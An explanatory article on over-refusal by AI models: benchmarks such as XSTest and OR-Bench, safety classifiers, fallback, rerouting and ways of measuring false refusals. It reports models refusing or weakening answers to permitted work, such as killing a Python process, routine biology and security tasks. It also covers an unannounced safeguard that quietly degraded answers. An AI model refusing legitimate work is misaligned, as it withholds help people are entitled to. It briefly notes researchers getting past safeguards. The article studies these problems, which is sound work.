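# Over-refusal in technical explanation and code: where safety tuning withholds useful answers

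## Why one technical answer can both help and harm

Over-refusal occurs when an AI model withholds or weakens an answer it should have given in full. It is a side effect of the measures AI companies use to stop their models from helping people build weapons, write malware or do other serious harm. Most of these measures rely on the text of a request, and in technical fields a harmful request and a harmless one can have identical wording.

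A hospital's computer administrator has found a malicious program on a server. She has deleted it twice, but it came back after a restart each time. An attacker has written such a program and wants it to survive restarts on someone else's server. Security specialists call this ability persistence, and both people ask a chatbot how a certain persistence mechanism works. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals that cyber defenders met, uses nearly this question as its example of wording that attackers and defenders share. A good answer explains how the program restarts itself, which can help the administrator remove it for good but can also help the attacker build a better one.

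The administrator could add that she is defending her own network, but the attacker can type the same thing just as easily. A human consultant could check a contract or call back a phone number, while a model often has only the conversation. Any policy for answering that question therefore applies to both people.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text, and adding it. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern these predictions. It usually runs in phases, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *OR-Bench*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, and it picks up knowledge of how malware works along with its other knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the model for particular tasks, and finally adjusts it with preference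 data, which records judgements about which of several answers is better. In one common method, a second model learns to imitate those judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe requests, and OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) recount in *XSTest*. In this kind of training, called safety tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliant answers, until the model also declines similar requests that were not in the training data. No developer can write out every harmful request, so the model has to generalise from examples, and it may learn the wrong feature, such as the word "kill" instead of an intention to hurt someone.

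Many products have a second layer, the safety classifier. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that check an exchange as it happens for harmful requests and outputs, and can block the main model from responding. To the user, this feels like a refusal by the model itself. When a classifier blocks Fable 5, the company's general-access model of June 2026, the user sees a notice and a less capable model takes over the request, which is known as fallback.

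A classifier can treat a harmless request as harmful (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). It typically gives each request a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which blocking starts. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also more administrators, while raising it lets more of both through. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

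Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, instead of drawing the line where the two kinds of error balance. A request therefore "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Over-refusal can therefore be a company's deliberate choice as well as a mistake.

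### Dual use and uplift

A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this overlap and argues that refusing by topic is too crude for security work. Anthropic goes further in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and calls all security capabilities dual use. They differ in how much they help each side. The classifiers should always block ransomware writing, which helps attackers far more than defenders, and allow patch installation and log reading, which help defenders almost exclusively.

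The administrator's question falls between these groups because it involves both persistence and malware reverse engineering. Anthropic lists persistence among the high-risk dual-use activities, which it intends to block for now. It lists malware reverse engineering, which means taking apart a malicious program to see how it works, among the benign ones. Anthropic says that an activity in the high-risk group is legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and whether they have permission. The administrator's question includes neither fact, but a classifier must still treat it as legitimate or harmful.

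How much such a decision matters depends on uplift, the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what is available elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same behaviour today would give no uplift, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

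A refusal can look prudent but achieve little when the answer would provide little uplift. If the answer is in every textbook, refusing wastes some of an honest user's time and barely slows an attacker. Developers may still block low-uplift answers. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same ones, but it still trained a new classifier to block the researchers' technique.

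The overlap between help and harm is widest in a handful of fields:

- In **security**, defenders have to study attacks, so their questions use the attackers' vocabulary.
- In **code**, a program that checks whether a flaw is real can closely resemble one that exploits it.
- In **biology**, a vaccine researcher needs to know what makes a pathogen dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of a model with the software that lets it act as an agent, found that refusal followed the surface language of a task. Flagged keywords could trigger a refusal on routine work, while a hazard concealed in a protein structure file could pass unnoticed.
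- In **chemistry**, a safety officer and a poisoner can both want to know how toxic a compound is. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own test report, names chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking as the areas where that model mostly refused harmless requests.
- In **medicine**, knowledge of drugs and diseases is also knowledge of how bodies fail. The refusals can reach well beyond any real overlap, though: *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) recorded them on standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and on exam questions about anatomy.

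### XSTest and OR-Bench

Research on over-refusal began with much sillier cases. According to a 2023 thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process. "Kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a running program. The same year, Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to find such failures systematically, and called them "exaggerated safety". It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning, another uses figures of speech, and others ask about violence in video games or for the definition of an alarming word.

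A model that answers everything would get full marks on these prompts, so the researchers added 200 unsafe ones. They made these by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They tested three models in several configurations and labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal.

Meta's Llama 2 did worst on the safe prompts. With its original system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text, it fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that used violent words in a safe context, such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private details. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the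 safe prompts but complied with most of the unsafe ones, while Llama 2 fully complied with no unsafe prompts.

Röttger and colleagues attributed the failures to lexical overfitting, an oversensitivity to particular words. If "killing" appears in the safety training data almost only in violent contexts, a model can learn to refuse because of the word alone. They could not check this directly because Meta had not published the data, but the pattern of refusals fits this explanation well. They also cautioned that XSTest can reveal a specific weakness, but its questions are short, simple and in English, so a good score does not show that a model handles harder cases.

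Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 3 could answer nearly all 250 safe prompts in *XSTest* properly. AIMS's page for the test, in a Stanford database that covers 81 models on it, now lists it as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to tell models apart.

OR-Bench was the attempt at something larger and harder. Its authors produced 80,000 prompts automatically, in three steps:

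1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence, privacy and deception.
2. The same model rewrote each one into five prompts that should be harmless but still provoke refusals.
3. Three other models voted on every rewritten prompt, and only those that a majority judged safe went into the set.

Checked against expert labels, the three models' combined vote wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejected 4% of safe ones. Few of the rewritten prompts were harmful to begin with, so harmful prompts make up only a small share of those accepted. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, for example, 16 of those pass alongside 864 safe ones, so about 1.8% of the accepted prompts are harmful.

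Two smaller sets accompany the main one. The first has about 1,000 "hard" prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. The second has 600 harmful prompts, which are there to identify models that answer indiscriminately. The way the hard prompts were selected makes refusal rates on them much higher than in everyday use. Some of them are also harmless only on a generous reading. For example, one asks for safe and legal ways to bring prohibited items into a secure area for a demonstration, and a sensible person might also hesitate to answer it.

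For their main result, Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models from eight families by how many harmful prompts they refused, then by how many safe prompts they refused. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. So most models had become safer largely by refusing more of everything. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo moved the opposite way. Over three releases, its refusals on the hard prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of harmful prompts.

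A correlation across models describes how developers had trained them up to 2024, and does not prove that every gain in safety must bring this much over-refusal. The GPT-4 models in the same test were much safer than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo but refused about as few safe prompts. The tradeoff also varied between models. Adding an instruction to be helpful and safe made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse around 35% more harmful prompts and around 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral's large model refused around 20% more harmful prompts and only around 10% more harmless ones.

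Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December that includes a version of OR-Bench among its five evaluations, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scores easier to defend but leaves out most of what professionals complain about.

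### From odd wording to expert work

Over-refusal has nearly disappeared on everyday prompts. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* of August 2025 reported refusals of 0.08% of the harmless requests in the company's own test, and Anthropic again reported very low rates in June 2026 for Fable 5 on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. The complaints now come from people doing specialist work. In *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) objects that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an attack in progress.

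These newer complaints are harder to settle. Refusing to kill a Python process comes from misreading the phrase, so better comprehension fixes it. But even a perfect reading of the administrator's question about persistence would not reveal who sent it. Better models can also make the problem worse, since they can give more help to someone who intends harm. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cited the model's increased cyber capabilities as the reason for a wider safety margin.

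Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic maintains its safeguards are as strong as before. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model as Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

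## The ways an answer is withheld or weakened

An outright refusal is the easiest form of withholding to notice and count. Other forms still give the user a reply, so both the user and a researcher who counts refusals can miss them. The table lists eight forms, ranging from the wording of the model's reply to information the model never learned.

| Form | Where it acts | What the user sees | Does a count of refusals catch it? |
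|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | In the model, as it answers | A reply that declines | Yes |
| Deflection to a professional | In the model, as it answers | Advice to ask a doctor or another expert | Only if the count includes replies that answer nothing |
| Vague or partial answer | In the model, as it answers | A reply with the key detail missing, sometimes without saying so | Usually not |
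| Classifier block | In a filter, before or during the answer | A notice, sometimes after half an answer | Yes, if the count includes the filter's notices |
| Fallback | In a filter, which hands over to a weaker model | A full answer, usually with a notice | Only if the weaker model refuses too |
| Account restriction | In the user's account, across many requests | Weaker answers, an identity check or a ban | Rarely |
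| Unannounced weakening | In or around the model, as it answers | An answer that looks normal | No |
| Knowledge left out or removed | In training, before release | "I don't know", or a wrong answer | No |

### Refusals, deflections and partial answers

An outright refusal wastes the user's time but does not mislead her, because she knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere. Refusals are also easy to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports a refusal rate of 0.01% on harmless requests without a system prompt, and 0.49% in the company's own chat product. The test covers sensitive subjects in seven languages and counts the prompts the model "declined to engage with", but a reply can engage with a question and still leave out what the user needed.

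A model can withhold an answer by deflecting the question. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks how far to reduce a drug's dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and the model recommends consulting a pharmacist. The reply is polite and on topic, but useless to her. A referral is over-refusal when it replaces an answer that the user should have had. In other cases it is part of the help, as when Anthropic trains its models to direct people in distress towards helplines and mental health professionals.

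A partial answer gives general or safe help and leaves out the risky detail. OpenAI trained this behaviour into GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model should help fully with low-risk dual-use requests about security and withhold instructions for harmful actions, such as stealing credentials. High-risk dual-use requests, such as those about complex ways of exploiting a flaw, fall between the two. For these the model should "safe-complete", giving the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk information.

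Refusals and partial answers can make a model seem to know less than it does. On a test of troubleshooting in biology, an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or safe-completed 30% of the questions, which lowered its score. When OpenAI assesses how dangerous a model might be, it avoids this underestimate by counting refusals and safe completions as correct answers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted partial refusals separately from full ones. It asked a pre-release version of Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, to help with AI safety research. The model never refused fully, but it refused partly in 7.2% of cases, which a count of full refusals would have missed. Three earlier Claude models refused partly in 14.6% to 18.1%.

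A company can also make a model give partial answers by changing its system prompt, without retraining it. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic changed the default system prompt so that the model would withhold doses, timing and combinations of illegal drugs, even from users who wanted to reduce the harm of taking them. The model could still give information that might save a life in an emergency. Developers who use the model through the API do not get this prompt automatically, so the same model can give different users different amounts of detail.

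### GPT-5.3-Codex: rerouting requests and accounts

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. At that level in its risk framework, a model could remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. OpenAI was not sure the model had reached that level, but applied the matching safeguards as a precaution.

Besides the model's own training, OpenAI uses a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether a prompt or an output concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out which risk group it belongs to. OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much risky content as possible, accepting many false alarms.

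OpenAI tested the reasoning model on examples that security experts had labelled. The model flagged 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. It flagged 88.8% of the coding model's risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, including borderline ones and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so these figures do not give the error rate in ordinary traffic. But security specialists routinely make borderline requests.

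After an alarm, OpenAI may reroute the traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. It also records strikes against each account, and experts review some cases. OpenAI can then warn the user, cut off the account's access to the advanced security abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

At launch, the checks that led to rerouting applied to whole accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for users of its coding tools, announced a plan to check individual requests instead in most cases. When the monitor flags someone by mistake, a check on each request affects only the requests that look suspicious, while a restriction on the account can also affect later, unrelated work, such as a programmer's work on a payroll form. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expected the monitor to flag some important and valuable uses.

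OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request that the company's safeguards can obstruct. Users can prove their identity to avoid or reverse this, and businesses can request access for a whole team. Verified users keep the advanced abilities, but the monitor still applies to them, and those who often seek help with harmful actions can lose access again.

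Users did not always learn that a different model had answered. When OpenAI published the help page, only the latest test version of its command-line program displayed a notice, and the company promised notices in its other products within days. The API's request logs also showed which model had responded. Anyone who used another product and did not read logs could have mistaken GPT-5.2's answer for the best the newer model could produce.

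Counting refusals would miss most of this, because GPT-5.2 usually gives an answer. Comparing the quality of answers would reveal rerouting of single requests, but could still miss restrictions on accounts. A researcher testing with a new account has no strikes, while a penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, may get them every week.

### Claude Fable 5: fallback with a notice

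Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The main response to flagged requests was fallback, in which Claude Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5. Anthropic listed three areas for fallback in its launch post: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competing model). At launch, most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8.

The security check has two stages. In the first, a small detector called a probe monitors the main model's internal activity as it processes the conversation. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the results from both stages together determine whether to block. Some simpler filters check only the text and can stop a request before it reaches the main model. With the two-stage check, the main model has already begun to process the request, but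 the user may not see any of its answer.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check the user's latest message along with files, stored memory, material from connected services and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a block. If the hospital's computer administrator asks an innocent question but uploads a server log with traces of an attack, the log may trigger the classifier.

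A block can also come late in a task. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a test that requires a model to exploit flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic wants to block these tasks, so the test does not measure false positives. But a classifier that triggers this late can also interrupt an honest user's half-finished project.

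Products handle flagged requests differently. In Anthropic's apps, Opus reruns the request in the same conversation, and a label identifies the model that answered. Opus then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so one flagged message can also weaken later answers to unrelated questions. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

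By default, the API blocks a flagged request and names its category, and developers have to set up fallback themselves. The block returns a stop reason and status code 200, which software normally treats as success, so a program that monitors only error codes would not notice it. Researchers who record these blocks should keep them separate from the model's own refusals, since combining the two hides which layer needs fixing.

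Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks as well as false positives, so it sets an upper limit on the disruption and does not measure the error rate. It is also an average over all users, many of whom never ask about security or biology, so the share can be much higher for specialists. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8.

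The loss from that fallback depends on how much worse the second model is. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which ran without the extra safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards thus lowered the overall score by at most a few points. If fallback caused the whole difference of 3.7 points, the affected attempts lost nearly 18 points on average. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. A programmer whose work resembles those tasks would lose far more from each switch.

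By September 2026, flagged biology and chemistry requests went to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive security techniques still went to Opus 4.8. Both models have their own safeguards, so either may also refuse. But the user at least learns from the notice that a stronger answer might exist, and she can report a mistake or look for another tool.

### Fable 5's unannounced safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard that gave no notice. It covered requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building software to train them across many machines or designing AI chips. Anthropic's launch post did not mention the safeguard. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users found it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

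Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. The passage names three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are patterns of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activity to push its output in a certain direction.
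- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of parameters, often extra ones, to change the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Nobody outside the company could check the estimate, because the affected users did not know they were affected. Anthropic reports that early prototypes also caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, and that the company tracked the problem until launch.

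Anthropic imposed the hidden restriction because it feared that Fable 5 would speed up AI development in general, and especially help competitors build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's practical explanation for the secrecy. People can repeatedly test a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

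This is a real advantage, since attackers would learn from a notice too. But the secrecy does serious harm to honest users. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why her training run keeps failing and gets a poor answer. She can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model made an ordinary mistake, or a safeguard interfered. She may lose days following bad advice, and she has no reason to report a false positive or try another model. Once she knows such a safeguard exists, she also has reason to doubt good answers.

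The objections began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that it would hamper people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work. While the safeguard stayed hidden, neither Neyshabur nor Anthropic could point to a user's experience to show who was right.

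Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas, and the API would give a reason for each block. On 11 June the company replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi credits the quick fix to the "massive negative reaction".

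The restriction remained, and in September Anthropic's help page still listed frontier AI development among the subjects that cause fallback. Willison welcomed the new openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. This fits Anthropic's original argument for secrecy, which was that a safeguard people can probe may need a wider margin. Even so, users are probably better off with more false positives and a notice than with fewer and no notice, because they can work around an error they know about and complain until the company fixes it.

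### Knowledge left out or removed in training

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or try to remove that knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Both approaches appeal most to developers of open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can leave out the classifiers and undo safety tuning with further training.

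When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it may say that it does not know or invent something instead of refusing. Refusal counts include neither response, and a knowledge test alone cannot show whether the gap is deliberate. For over-refusal, the main concern is how much harmless knowledge is lost along with the dangerous knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out texts with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. That is good news for a programmer or a historian, but average scores on unrelated tasks don't show whether the models lost knowledge of the harmless biology closest to the filtered texts, which a vaccine researcher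 may need.

The study also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore restricts legitimate researchers less if they can supply the relevant papers themselves, but the same is true of attackers.

Unlearning has done more damage to knowledge close to its target. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from a model of about 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only about one percentage point, but it lost much more on that test's virology and computer security questions, the subjects nearest to the removed knowledge.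 Virologists and security staff can therefore lose much more than the average suggests, and verified access cannot restore knowledge that the model no longer has.

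## How over-refusal is defined and measured

Researchers can count refusals directly, but they can call one an over-refusal only after deciding that the model should have answered, and people disagree about when it should. According to *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of refusals in biosecurity "has no single correct answer", because the best policy depends on the law, an institution's values and the other controls on who can use the model. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research, but the paper does not treat every refusal of them as a mistake. A refusal shows only that the model is stricter than the journals that published the methods. A company might want that strictness in a free chatbot but not in a service for verified scientists.

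### Hard cases for the definition

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology prompts by who should get an answer. Under its labels, models should refuse 249 of the prompts for practically everyone, answer 144 for everyone, and answer the remaining 149 only for verified researchers. This last group covers subjects such as measuring the amount of a pathogen in a sample.

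The test assumes that a member of the public is asking, so a model earns credit for refusing any of these 149 prompts. On a service open only to verified virologists, the same refusals would be errors, and the researchers would have to reverse the scoring for more than a quarter of the prompts. Some doubt would remain even then, because checking a user's identity does not reveal her intentions, as Marshall and colleagues point out.

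Two benchmarks can score nearly the same request in opposite ways. *BioSecBench-Refusal* includes a routine task to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom, and it counts a refusal as a refusal of legitimate work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group describes one kind of task for a low-risk, a medium-risk and a high-risk target. One high-risk prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and the main measure counts a refusal as a success. The risk level depends only on the target, for example whether it is a toxin, and not on the new protein's purpose.

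Some questions are harmless alone but not in a series. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that misuse is unlikely to come from a single prompt, because a wrongdoer would need many exchanges with the model and laboratory results in between. A model could therefore be right to refuse the ninth question in a conversation even if that question deserves an answer on its own, but a grader who sees only that question will record an over-refusal. BioTIER and RefusalBench present each question in isolation, so they can't credit such a refusal or detect a model that would answer the whole series. Companies can look for patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says the company keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests.

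A longer series of steps is also more likely to include a wrongful refusal. If a model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless steps, and each refusal is independent of the others, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one wrongful refusal. Weidener and colleagues note that in an automated pipeline, one refusal stops the work instead of making the result slightly worse.

Some studies count vague replies as refusals. Suppose the hospital pharmacist who needs a reduced dose gets a page on why failing kidneys matter, with no dose in it. Under Marshall and colleagues' rule, this is a refusal because it replaces the information she wanted with related information. If the reply gave her part of what she wanted, or all of it with warnings attached, it would count as help. Campbell and colleagues also counted generic guidance without usable detail as refusal in their study of cyber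 defenders.

Weidener and colleagues avoided a yes-or-no choice by using five levels: full answer, partial answer, indirect refusal (which deflects or answers a different question), direct refusal, and no usable response. They could then calculate several refusal rates from the same 13,389 replies:

- **30.2%**, counting direct and indirect refusals
- **31.5%**, adding replies with no usable response
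- **47.3%**, adding partial answers as well

None of these is a rate of over-refusal, because the prompts include many that the researchers wanted models to refuse.

### False refusal rate and Youden's J

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A model that refuses 30 of 300 harmless requests has a false refusal rate of 10%. On the low-risk prompts in RefusalBench, the average rate was 20.0% by the narrowest count above and 38.0% by the widest.

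The rate also depends on which harmless requests the researchers pick. In BioTIER, 10 of the 24 themes that models should always answer were deliberately chosen to be close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio, which made the test, reports in its summary *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that overcautious models mostly refused questions at this boundary and seldom refused plainly benign biology. A test of only school biology would give the same models much lower rates.

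Youden's J, a measure that statisticians devised for medical tests, combines this rate with the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so that answering everything earns no credit:

**J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused**

A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A negative score means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

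J is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. If a hypothetical model A refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, its J is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If model B refuses 98% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, its J is 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. B would look safer in a count of refusals because it refuses more of both kinds of request, but it is worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

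Even so, A is not the right choice for every purpose, because J gives a percentage point of missed harm the same weight as a percentage point of lost help. A lets through 20% of harmful requests and B only 2%, so a company that fears one catastrophic answer more than a thousand annoyed users may reasonably prefer B.

J also depends on which requests are classed as harmful, and people disagree about that. Weidener and colleagues calculated it twice for each model, using the same low-risk prompts as the harmless set both times. For the harmful set, they first used the high-risk research prompts, such as the one about the bacterial toxin, and then 15 separate prompts with an openly harmful aim and no research purpose. Between the first harmful set and the second, J rose from 0.064 to 0.889 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and fell from 0.379 to 0.064 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini.

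So the two models swap places. Nemotron usually refused the openly harmful requests but treated research on dangerous targets much like any other research. Whether its scores show good judgement or a gap in its refusals depends on whether one thinks scientists should get help with such research.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

J does not account for how rare harmful requests are in ordinary use. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

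| | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 5,095 | about 0.5% |

About 5,000 of the 5,095 blocked requests, or 98%, are harmless. Yet the filter is excellent by most standards, with a J of 0.945, and it lets through 99.5% of harmless requests. A critic and the company can therefore each cite an accurate figure to support their side. For even half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to block no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

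Test sets hide this effect because they contain so many harmful prompts. BioTIER has 542 prompts, and models should refuse 398 of them when they come from the public. The same hypothetical filter would correctly block about 378 of those and wrongly block about one of the other 144, so almost every block would look justified. The false refusal rate can carry over from a test to real use if the harmless prompts resemble what people ask, but the proportion of blocks that are mistaken can carry over only if harmful requests are equally common in both.

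To measure its false refusal rate, a company also has to work out which blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic gives this as another reason for keeping Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions under this rule.

### Three figures for Claude Fable 5

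At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, three organisations published very different accounts of how often its safeguards intervened. Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had tested the model before release, recorded it on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, described a high rate of refusals, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts that rate at nearly 100%.

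| Who counted | Out of what | Share with a refusal or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of practical work | 2% |
| Anthropic | Sessions of all users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in the whole Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% |
| Evaluators at Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
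| Vals AI | Biology and security questions | Nearly 100% |

All of these can be true because requests on restricted subjects are spread unevenly among users. If 4 sessions in 100 concern a restricted subject and every one of them falls back, the average fallback rate is 4%, but a biologist gets a fallback every time. Artificial Analysis got a higher average because its index contains many science questions, which produced most of the fallbacks.

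The units also differ. If one request in a forty-request session triggers a fallback, the whole session counts as affected, even though only one request in forty was. Converting Anthropic's figure into a rate per request therefore requires knowing how many requests the sessions contained.

None of the figures is a false refusal rate, and Anthropic's figure also includes correct blocks. Most of the test questions are harmless to answer, so refusals of them come closer to what users mean by over-refusal. But Anthropic would not call all of these refusals classifier errors, because it had chosen to block broadly. It still warns that users of Fable 5.2 should expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and it does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research.

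The effect of refusals on a benchmark score depends on how the tester counts them. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once using Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. That drop comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test.

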